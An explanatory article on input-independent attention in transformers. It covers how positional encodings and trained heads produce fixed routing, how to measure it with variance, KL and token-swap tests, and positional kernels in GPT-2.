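# Input-independent attention and what fixed routing means for interpreting transformers

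## How an attention head decides where to read

Input-independent attention is attention in a transformer that follows the same or nearly the same pattern whatever text the model is processing. The transformer is the standard neural network architecture for building large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Its distinctive part is the attention head, a small unit that moves information from one place in a text to another. Many heads in trained models read from the token just before the current one, from a short stretch of recent text, or from the very first position, and they do this on almost every input. This differs from the usual description, in which a head selects its sources by content, so that the position of a pronoun, for example, reads from the noun the pronoun stands for.

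Input-independent attention is mainly a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. A head with a constant attention pattern has one fewer part that changes with the input, so it seems easier to interpret, though how much easier depends on what the other parts do.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, with $d = 512$ in the base model.

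From there on, every position has its own vector, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each component takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry, and these scores become the probabilities.

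A layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP. The MLP multiplies a position's vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

Only attention heads can move information between positions. An MLP runs on each position separately, with the same weights, so it can only transform what is already there.

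Layer normalisation keeps a vector's values in a workable range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Current models do this before each head and MLP, and some, such as Llama 2, use a variant (RMSNorm) that skips subtracting the mean. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that if an analyst treats the standard deviation as a constant, the operation is linear apart from a shift and can be folded into the next weight matrix. In a running model the standard deviation varies, a small complication that affects most claims that some part of a transformer is "linear".

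Models that predict the next token also need a causal mask, which lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Without it, a model in training could copy the next token from the position to its right. The mask makes part of every attention pattern independent of the input even before training, because all weights on later positions are zero and the first position puts all its weight on itself.

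### Scores, weights and values

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$, after normalisation. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them produce a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$ at each position, all of them much shorter than $x_i$ (64 numbers against 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the key length $d_h$:

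$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The division keeps long vectors from producing enormous scores, at which training stalls. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}.$$

Only the differences between scores matter here. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights as they were, while a lead of 1 over a rival means 2.7 times its weight and a lead of 5 means about 148 times. The full table of weights $a_{ij}$ for one head on one input is the attention pattern. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

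$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O.$$

The four matrices fall into two pairs. Queries and keys are used only in their dot product, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ act as a single matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are always applied one after the other, so they also act as a single matrix, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what it writes as a result. Two heads could share a QK circuit and have opposite effects, one raising the probability of the token it reads from and the other lowering it. "Routing" refers to the movement of information from one position to another according to the attention pattern, which the QK circuit sets.

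Take the three tokens "the cat sat" and a head with $d_h = 4$. Let the query at "sat" be $(2, 0, 1, 0)$ and the keys be $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ for "the", $(1, 0, 2, 1)$ for "cat" and $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ for "sat". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 0, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. These sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the query at "cat" is $(0, 2, 0, 0)$, the same steps fill in the rest of the pattern:

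| Reading position | from "the" | from "cat" | from "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| "sat" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Suppose the OV circuit turns "the" into $(1, 0)$, "cat" into $(0, 1)$ and "sat" into $(1, 1)$, where we show only two coordinates of the residual stream. At the position of "sat", the head adds $0.09 \cdot (1,0) + 0.67 \cdot (0,1) + 0.24 \cdot (1,1)$, or about $(0.33, 0.91)$.

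Swapping the first two words gives "cat the sat". If the keys depend only on the words, the weight of 0.67 moves with "cat" to the first position, and the output is again $(0.33, 0.91)$. A head with fixed routing instead gives the last position the weights 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 whatever the words are. After the swap, this head reads mostly from "the". Its output changes to $(0.91, 0.33)$ even though its routing is constant, because the values still come from the words.

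### How position gets into the score

The equations above don't include a token's position. Unless the vectors encode position, two identical tokens at different distances get identical scores, at least in the first layer, before attention has mixed information between tokens. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, mention that a model with a causal mask can in theory recover positional information without such an encoding, but practical models nearly always add one.

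The older method adds a vector for each absolute position to the token embedding. Vaswani and colleagues computed these vectors from sines and cosines of the position at many wavelengths, and got nearly identical results when the model learned them instead. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model studied in much of the research on attention heads, uses learned vectors. Because the position vectors enter the residual stream with the token embeddings, position can affect the queries, keys and values.

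Most recent models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE adds nothing to the stream. Instead, each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A dot product depends on the angle between two vectors, so rotating both by the same amount changes nothing, and only the distance between the two positions affects the score:

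$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\, k),$$

where $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$. In the standard setting the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by little more than a ten-thousandth of a radian. If a query and a key of length 1 point the same way in the fastest pair before rotation, that pair contributes 1 to the dot product at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one and −0.42 at distance two. The slowest pair contributes nearly the same amount at any ordinary distance.

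*Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) calls RoPE the mainstream choice for large language models and gives Llama and Qwen as examples. RoPE rotates only the queries and keys. This keeps absolute position out of the values, as *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes in comparing Gemma-2 with GPT-2. A third family of methods changes the attention scores directly rather than the vectors. In ALiBi, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes, each head subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, at a rate the designers fix in advance.

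Under any of these schemes, an attention score can depend on both a token's content and its position. Training determines how much each matters in a given head, and the architecture allows a head's scores to depend almost entirely on position.

### Loss, perplexity and ablation

The loss of a language model is the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next; lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ablation means disabling a component and measuring how much performance drops.

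*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, from mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Replacing only the attention pattern with a constant one is milder than either, because the head still carries values from the current text.

### The heads that read from next door

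"Attention Is All You Need" presented attention as selection by content. Vaswani and colleagues defined the weight on each value through a "compatibility function" of query and key, and they stressed that attention could model dependencies regardless of distance. They also suggested, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret. They encoded position with sines and cosines because they expected these to make it easy for a model to learn to attend by relative position. In 2017, nobody knew how much trained heads would do so.

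In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded BERT's attention patterns on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. BERT is a Google model that fills in missing words, so it reads in both directions. Four of its 144 heads put, on average, more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. Attention spread evenly over a passage of 128 tokens, the maximum length, would have given each token less than 1%.

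Nine heads out of 144 is not many, but the same study warns that a head tracking position can appear to track grammar. Clark and colleagues tested how well single heads link grammatically related words, and compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed offset. For direct objects, the best head was right 86.8% of the time and the rule 40.0%, which is strong evidence that the head selects words by something other than distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, the figures were 70.4% and 70.2%, so the head's accuracy on that relation gives no reason to think it uses anything more than position.

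Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that the GPT-2 head whose attention agreed best with grammar was also the one whose pattern varied least from sentence to sentence. They had expected heads that attend by position to match grammatical relations poorly. This head put 42% of its attention on grammatically related words because it attended to the previous token, and in their corpus a token had a 42% chance of being grammatically related to its neighbour.

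In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied which heads matter in a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. The encoder had 48 heads over six layers. They labelled a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and in practice that position was always the token just before or just after. The positional heads were largely the same ones that ranked highest on the paper's measure of contribution to the output.

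They then attached a learned on-off gate to every head and trained the model further with a penalty for each open gate. On English–Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, by 0.15 points from about 30. Heads with positional and grammatical roles were pruned last. (Kadem and Zheng's review reports the reverse, with positional heads among the least important, but the 2019 paper does not support that claim.) As pruning continued, some roles moved between heads, and positional heads started to track grammar too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a translation encoder needs to read from adjacent words than that any one head does only that.

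None of this shows that a head's attention pattern is constant. A BERT head that puts an average of 50% of its attention on the previous token can still distribute the other half according to the text. Voita and colleagues' criterion considers only which position gets the largest weight, and it allows exceptions one time in ten. Later work uses tighter definitions. Urrutia and colleagues, for example, swap tokens and check whether a head's attention stays at the same positions or follows the tokens. They find both kinds of head in the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, so the neighbour-reading heads reported in 2019 are not limited to early models.

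Two questions remain. The first is how much of the attention in a trained transformer is fixed, meaning that a constant pattern could replace it with little increase in loss. The second is whether fixed attention makes the model easier to interpret. If a head's pattern never changes, its QK circuit needs no further explanation on any particular input, and what remains is a weighted sum passed through one matrix. But the model still has to respond differently to different texts, and the values, the MLPs and the heads in later layers may simply do that computation instead.

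## What it means for attention not to depend on the input

Researchers use "fixed", or near-synonyms such as "static" and "positional", to mean four different things, so how much of a model's attention is fixed depends on the definition. The four overlap less than you would expect from the shared vocabulary, and the usual measurements detect different ones.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

In the strictest sense, a head has a constant pattern. The weight $a_{ij}$ depends only on the positions $i$ and $j$, so every text of the same length gets the same table of weights. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives this idea a simple form by splitting the score into a content term and a position term:

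$$s_{ij} = e(t_i)^{\top} W_c\, e(t_j) + \varphi(i)^{\top} W_p\, \varphi(j).$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $e(t_i)$ is a vector for its content, $\varphi(i)$ is a vector for its position, and $W_c$ and $W_p$ are learned matrices. The paper considers tasks in which the position to read from depends only on $i$ and the length of the text, such as reading the previous token, the first token or the token half the text's length back. A head with these scores has a constant pattern if, within each row of scores, the content term is the same for every source token. The term need not be zero, because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax.

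In a looser sense, positional choice, the attention pattern can vary with the current token but not with the tokens at other positions. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on short sequences of letters followed by numbers. Each number gives the distance back to the next token in a chain, and the answer is the letter where the chain ends. When the current token was a "2", heads in the trained model attended two tokens back, whatever token was there.

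The same paper shows how a single RoPE head can do this. Every token gets the same key, a vector $v$ of length 1. The query for the number $m$ is $v$ turned backwards by $m$ steps, so the rotation that RoPE applies brings it into line with $v$ exactly $m$ tokens back. The score is

$$s_{ij} = \cos\big((i - j - m)\,\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per token. With $\theta = 0.8$ and $m = 3$, the score is 1 at three tokens back and 0.70 at two or four. Changing the "3" to a "5" moves the peak to five tokens back, while changing any of the source tokens does nothing. Queries and keys in one of the trained layers had a similar arrangement.

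A head that chooses tokens by position can still depend heavily on content. After the first layer, a head computes its query from a residual stream vector to which earlier heads have added information from elsewhere in the text. In principle, the head could look three tokens back in a question and five tokens back in a statement.

A token-determined pattern reverses this. The head's preferences depend on which tokens are present but not on their order or on what they mean in context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* defines $W_{st}$ as the average attention that a token of type $s$ gives to a token of type $t$, over all the texts where $t$ is available to read. If no token repeats, the predicted weights on a new text are these averages, rescaled to add up to one:

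$$\hat a_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}},$$

where the sum runs over the tokens in the text. The head in the "the cat sat" example whose weight of 0.67 moved with "cat" behaves this way. If we delete "the", its weights on "cat" and "sat" go from 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.73 and 0.27. The weights change but their ratio does not. What stays fixed is a table indexed by the vocabulary, and the table indexed by positions is different for almost every text.

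Finally, attention is frozen when an analyst runs the model on one prompt, records the attention patterns, and holds them fixed while tracing the rest of the computation. Each head's output is then a weighted sum of values with constant attention weights, and this description is exact for that prompt. Any head can be frozen this way, including one whose pattern changes completely on the next prompt.

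### Which property implies which

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximates first-layer attention in GPT-2 Small with a formula that puts three of these properties side by side:

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{p(i, j, t_i)\; c(i, t_j, t_i)}{\sum_{l \le i} p(i, l, t_i)\; c(i, t_l, t_i)}.$$

The positional factor $p$ is the pattern the head would have if all the tokens were identical. The content factor $c$ raises or lowers a position's weight according to the token there. For the six heads Gibson studied most closely, the approximation typically misplaces about 5% of the attention relative to the true pattern.

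If $c$ is the same for every source token, it cancels, and the head selects source tokens by position alone. If $p$ also doesn't depend on the current token, the pattern is constant. If instead $p$ is the same at every position, $p$ cancels, and the pattern depends on the tokens but not on the order of the source tokens. Gibson found that $p$ depends only weakly on the current token in this layer, so heads there that ignore the source tokens have nearly constant patterns.

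A constant pattern is therefore a special case of positional choice, but positional choice doesn't always produce a constant pattern, as the number-reading heads show. A pattern can be both constant and token-determined only if it spreads attention evenly. On a text that repeats one token, a token-determined head must give every position the same weight, since nothing distinguishes them. If its pattern is also constant, it must do the same on every other text of that length. A previous-token head is constant but far from even, so a table of token preferences describes it badly, because the head gives "cat" nearly all its attention when "cat" is the previous token and almost none otherwise. This is probably why *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found positional heads when it ranked heads by how far they depart from their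 average token preferences.

Being able to freeze a head's attention doesn't imply any of the other three properties, but those properties determine how far the frozen pattern carries over to new prompts. A constant pattern carries over to any text of the same length. A pattern based on positional choice carries over only where the queries are the same. A token-determined pattern carries over to a reordering of the same tokens if the analyst moves the attention weights along with them.

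### Distance from the mean pattern

The direct way to test for a constant pattern is to run a head on many texts and measure how far its patterns stray from their mean. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, compare two such measures as ways of picking heads for replacement. Write $a^{(n)}_{ij}$ for the weights on text $n$ out of $N$ texts of length $T$, and $\bar a_{ij}$ for the mean pattern. The variance score is

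$$s^{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2} \sum_{n} \sum_{i,j} \big(a^{(n)}_{ij} - \bar a_{ij}\big)^2,$$

and the other score uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$s^{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N\,T} \sum_{n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} a^{(n)}_{ij} \log \frac{a^{(n)}_{ij}}{\bar a_{ij}}.$$

Both are zero when the pattern never changes. Measuring from the mean makes sense because no other constant pattern fits better. Li and colleagues show that the expected squared error of any constant pattern equals the error of the mean plus the squared distance between that pattern and the mean. The mean therefore has the smallest error, which is the variance. The mean also minimises the KL divergence in the direction used here, while in the opposite direction the best constant pattern is the softmax of the average scores. None of this guarantees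 a small change in the model's loss, which also depends on the values the head moves.

Suppose two heads, one diffuse and one sharp, produce these weights on two inputs:

| Head | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum of squared deviations | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30) | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Sharp | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | 0.64 | 0.368 |

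The diffuse head's mean weight is 0.25 at every position. On each input, two weights differ from the mean by 0.05, so the squared deviations sum to 0.005. The sharp head's mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and two weights differ from it by 0.4, so the squared deviations sum to 0.32. Both heads swap which positions they weight more heavily between the inputs, but the sharp head's variance is 64 times as large.

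Part of that gap reflects a real difference between the heads. Between the two inputs, the diffuse head moves 10% of its attention and the sharp head moves 80%, so substituting a constant pattern distorts the diffuse head's weights less. For someone choosing heads to replace, this may be all that matters. But the low variance does not show that the diffuse head's attention is independent of content.

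Variance makes diffuse heads look less dependent on the input than sharp ones, even when their attention changes just as much. KL divergence does not have this particular bias. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens on one input and over 100 different tokens on another. Each of the 200 weights is only 0.005 from its mean, and the squared deviations add up to 0.01 over the two inputs. For a head that moves all its attention from one token to another, they add up to 1.0. The average KL divergence is 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) for both heads.

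The bias appears in trained models. In models with 124 million parameters, Li and colleagues measured how diffuse attention was in the quarter of heads with the lowest variance, on a scale from 0 (all attention on one token) to 1 (even attention). These heads averaged 0.837, against 0.678 for other heads with the same distribution over layers. They put 19.0% of their attention on the most recent 64 tokens, while the other heads put 40.7% there. Across 118 heads in one of the models, the rank correlation between variance and diffuseness was −0.798. A list of low-variance heads therefore contains many broad averagers, not just the neighbour-reading heads that Clark and Voita described.

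### Swapping tokens

Variance and KL divergence can reveal that an attention pattern changes, but not why. To investigate the cause, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) hold the query fixed and shuffle the keys among the earlier positions. A head acts positionally on that input if every position keeps its score (invariance), and symbolically if every score moves with its key (equivariance). Because the query stays fixed, "positional" covers both constant patterns and patterns in which the query determines the positions attended to.

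Whether a head acts symbolically or positionally affects what it can compute. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a one-layer model whose only head acts symbolically cannot return the token at a requested position, because reordering the earlier tokens doesn't change its output. A positional head that only copies what it reads cannot find the entry belonging to a given name. They also construct a small case in which an MLP after the positional head recovers the right entry.

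To score real heads, they divide the text into blocks and let $d_k$ be the average attention on block $k$. They swap blocks $k$ and $l$, and compare the pair of averages before the swap, $v = (d_k, d_l)$, with the pair at the same two places afterwards, $v'$. Writing $\tilde v = (d_l, d_k)$ for the original pair in reverse order, the scores are

$$s_{\text{pos}} = \sum \alpha \cos(v', v), \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \sum \alpha \cos(v', \tilde v).$$

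The cosine is 1 when two pairs have the same proportions and 0 when they have no attention in common. The weights $\alpha$ sum to one over all swaps and are larger for swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention.

The following table compares all the measures on four idealised heads that read from four earlier positions. The first three heads each put all their attention on one position. The number is equally often 1, 2, 3 or 4, and "cat" appears equally often in each position. The last two columns count only swaps that involve the position a head reads from.

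| Head | Average squared deviation | Average KL | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the previous token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads a number and looks that far back | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads from "cat", wherever it stands | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0 | 1 |
| Spreads attention evenly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Showing that a head's attention pattern is constant and that position produces it requires both kinds of measurement. The number-reading head cannot be distinguished from the head that attends to "cat" by distance from the mean alone, or from a plain previous-token head by permutation scores alone.

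The permutation scores are also inflated for diffuse heads. Suppose both heads in the two-input example are purely symbolic, and the second input is the first with two tokens swapped. For that swap, the sharp head's positional score is 0.22, but the diffuse head's is 0.92, because (0.30, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.30) are nearly parallel. A high positional score is therefore weak evidence that a head is positional unless its symbolic score is low.

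A narrower test changes one key and leaves everything else alone. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies it to a head that helps predict closing brackets by attending to the matching opening bracket. The experimenters replaced the matching bracket's key with the key of a different type of opening bracket from the same position in another sequence. Over 6,212 substitutions, the average attention to that position fell from 0.1833 to 0.0632. It would not have changed if the head chose where to attend by position alone. The remaining attention could come from position or from features that all opening brackets share.

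### Why a head can be both positional and symbolic

A head that spreads its attention evenly meets every definition so far. Its pattern is constant, it ignores the source tokens, and it also ignores their order. Urrutia and colleagues prove that this is the only way to be fully positional and fully symbolic at once, and call the result the exclusion principle. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in a score when a different key takes over a position, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the average squared change when a key moves to a different position. Then the variance of the head's scores over the earlier positions satisfies

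$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}.$$

The proof compares the scores of two tokens, each in its own position, in two steps. The first step puts the second token in the first token's position, which leaves the score unchanged if the head is positional. The second step moves the second token back to its own position, which leaves the score unchanged if the head is symbolic. If the head is both, all the scores must be equal, and the softmax gives every earlier position the same weight. If both averages are 0.01, the scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.14, and two positions whose scores differ by that much differ in weight by only 15%.

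The theorem leaves out the current token's position. A head that puts 99% of its attention on the current token and spreads the rest evenly also counts as both positional and symbolic.

Near-uniform heads occur in practice, particularly early in training. In their 2026 experiments with letters and numbers, Urrutia and colleagues recorded heads' positional and symbolic scores throughout training. Both scores started high in every layer because randomly initialised heads attend almost evenly. The scores later separated, and the model reached its best accuracy only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. An analyst who looked only at the positional score at the start would have mistaken the untrained heads for positional ones.

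### The profile of real models

For their main measurements, Urrutia and colleagues used prompts listing 256 people and the colour each one likes, followed by a question about one person. Each sentence was one block. They chose nine evenly spaced blocks and swapped them with one another, then repeated this with the question asking about the person in each of the nine blocks in turn. They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with eight heads each, and to two small Llama-3.2 and two small Qwen2 models.

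In Gemma, early-layer heads had high positional scores and late-layer heads tended to be symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, as expected from the exclusion principle for heads that attend unevenly. The follow-up by Urrutia and colleagues describes the same progression from positional to symbolic as common to many real models.

The prompts are highly regular, which limits how far these results extend to ordinary prose. A head that attended equally to the word "likes" in every sentence would score as uniform, because each block would receive the same average attention, even though the head depends strongly on content. Swapping two sentences also changes the context preceding the tokens between them, so beyond the first layer the swap alters some keys as well as moving them, and the scores only approximate the definitions.

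### Fixed for which texts

A head's attention pattern can be fixed on one set of texts and vary on another. The extreme case is a text that repeats one token. In the first layer of a RoPE model, each head's keys for that text are identical before rotation, so every head acts positionally on it, including heads that are strongly symbolic on other texts.

Smaller changes matter too. Urrutia and colleagues found that symbolic behaviour predominated in Gemma when the question in the colour prompts concerned the first person on the list, and that the balance gradually reversed as they moved the question towards the last person. The model and prompt format stayed the same, so a head's label depended partly on the answer's position.

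Gibson shows that the kind of text can matter even for heads with weak preferences. These heads average over a long stretch of text, so the denominator in the formula for $a_{ij}$ is a sum over many tokens. It barely changes between texts with a similar mix of tokens, just as the average of a large sample barely changes from one sample to the next. As long as the denominator stays the same, a token's weight depends only on the token, its position and the current token. But some of these heads give more weight to stop words (very common words such as "the"), and program code contains an unusual proportion of them. Among 1,000 web texts, programming texts were outliers for two of the six heads, so weights calibrated on English prose would be wrong for a page of Java.

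Text length is another condition, because "half a text back" is a different distance in texts of different lengths, and a mean pattern for 4,096 tokens has no entry for position 5,000. The sample also matters. Li and colleagues estimated the mean patterns for their 4,096-token models from 32 sequences, so we can't tell from them what the heads do on kinds of text too rare to appear in that sample. A claim that a head is fixed is therefore incomplete without a description of the texts it covers.

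A measure computed from the weights alone avoids this dependence, at a price. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, considers RoPE heads and writes the QK circuit as a matrix $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ that varies with the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens. The measure is the average relative change in that matrix as the distance grows:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_{QK}(\Delta) - W_{QK}(0) \rVert^2}{\lVert W_{QK}(0) \rVert^2},$$

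where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's maximum length, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $\rho$ is zero, none of these distances affects the scores on any text, and the head can only be symbolic over that range.

Bento tested $\rho$ on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads all fell within the lowest 7% to 30% of $\rho$ values, as expected of heads that match content. High values are less informative. $\rho$ can register changes that shift a whole row of scores equally, even though the softmax removes such shifts. More importantly, $\rho$ measures how strongly position could affect a head's scores, so a head with a high value may still ignore position on the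 texts it actually receives.

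## How a trained head comes to attend by position

A head can attend by position only if position affects its queries, its keys or the softmax that follows. Trained heads use GPT-2's position vectors and RoPE's rotations in different ways, and the causal mask provides some positional information in both cases.

### Splitting the score into position and content

Write $e(t_j)$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$ and $\varphi(j)$ for GPT-2's position vector, and ignore layer normalisation for the moment. In the first layer, a head's key at position $j$ is the sum of a token part and a position part:

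$$k_j = e(t_j) W_K + \varphi(j) W_K.$$

The score is then also a sum. The softmax exponentiates it, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\exp(s_{ij}) = \underbrace{\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot \varphi(j) W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)}_{p_{ij}} \; \underbrace{\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot e(t_j) W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)}_{c_{ij}}.$$

This is the source of the position factor and content factor in Gibson's formula. Doubling every $p_{ij}$ in a row would leave the attention weights unchanged, so *Positional kernels of attention heads* rescales the position factors to add up to one and calls the result the head's positional kernel:

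$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_{l \le i} p_{il}}.$$

We can't tell from the kernel alone whether the head's pattern is constant, because the content factors can reshape it. Suppose a kernel puts 0.9 on the previous token and no token's content factor is more than twice another's. If the previous token's factor is half that of every other token, it gets $0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)$, or 82% of the attention. If its factor is twice that of every other token, it gets 95%. With the same limit on the content factors and a kernel spread evenly over 100 tokens, the pattern looks flat on every text, but a single token's weight can be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, a fourfold range.

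### Three shapes of kernel

GPT-2 Small's first layer has 12 heads, and their kernels come in three shapes. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes what the content factors add to them:

| Kernel | Heads | Reach | Content factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and local | 3, 4, 7 | About 5 tokens | Varies strongly between tokens |
| Slowly decaying | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | About 50 tokens | Head 1 attends almost entirely to copies of the current token; head 6 favours keywords, head 8 stop words; head 9 is fairly even |
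| Nearly uniform | 5, 11 | The whole text | Head 5 attends almost entirely to copies of the current token; the role of head 11 is unclear |

Heads 1 and 9 have similar kernels, but head 1 reads from repeated words and head 9 from recent text in general. Even the local heads, which look the most positional, have large content factors. They seem to join pieces of words and common phrases, and that depends on what the adjacent tokens are.

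The local kernels keep their shape as the current position moves along the text, so the head treats a phrase the same way wherever it occurs.

*Positional kernels of attention heads* summarises a kernel's width by its effective token count,

$$\text{ETC} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \pi_{ij}^2},$$

which equals $m$ for a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens. A kernel that halves with each step back has a count of 3, and one that shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens has a count of about 100. In practice, the calculation leaves out the first few positions, because many later heads attend to the start of the text when they have nothing to contribute.

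In later layers the residual stream no longer splits neatly into a token vector and a position vector, so the same post estimates the kernels there by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 web texts. These averages differ only in their positional part if the average content is the same at every position. The same three kernel shapes appear in these layers. Local kernels are common in the third and fourth layers of GPT-2 Small. The second layer has more broad kernels, and many of its heads act almost purely as fixed kernels. Three known induction heads in the sixth layer have nearly uniform kernels, as expected of heads that search for content.

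These later kernels are only a rough guide. A model can compute new positional information as it processes a text, such as which sentence of a paragraph a token is in. A head that used this information would attend by position in an ordinary sense, but averaging over 500 texts would blur its pattern because the full stops fall in different places in each text.

### What layer normalisation does to the split

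GPT-2 normalises each vector before passing it to a head. With the learned scaling folded into the weights, this mostly amounts to dividing $e(t_j) + \varphi(j)$ by its length. The positional part of the key becomes $\varphi(j) W_K / |e(t_j) + \varphi(j)|$, which depends on the token through this length, and the token part likewise depends on the position.

Two properties of the trained vectors limit the damage. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that token and position vectors are almost at right angles. The largest cosine between them is 0.15, and that value comes from a malformed token. The position vectors also have similar lengths after the first 100 positions. By Pythagoras,

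$$|e(t_j) + \varphi(j)| \approx \sqrt{|e(t_j)|^2 + C^2},$$

with $C$ about 3.35 in GPT-2 Small. Position has dropped out of the divisor, so the content factor depends on the token alone, as the split requires.

The position factor still depends on the token, because embeddings differ in length. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* replaces the divisor with its average, which is wrong by at most 15% for any token. The effect of this error depends on the size of the positional score. With "the" as the current token, that score is close to 0 around position 500, so a 15% error has almost no effect. Around position 1,000 the score is close to 5, so a 15% error multiplies or divides the position factor by $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1. In a head that averages over dozens of tokens, these errors largely cancel. This helps explain why Gibson's approximation misplaced only about 5%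 of the attention in the broad heads. That result is weaker evidence that the approximation is accurate for a head that reads from one or two tokens.

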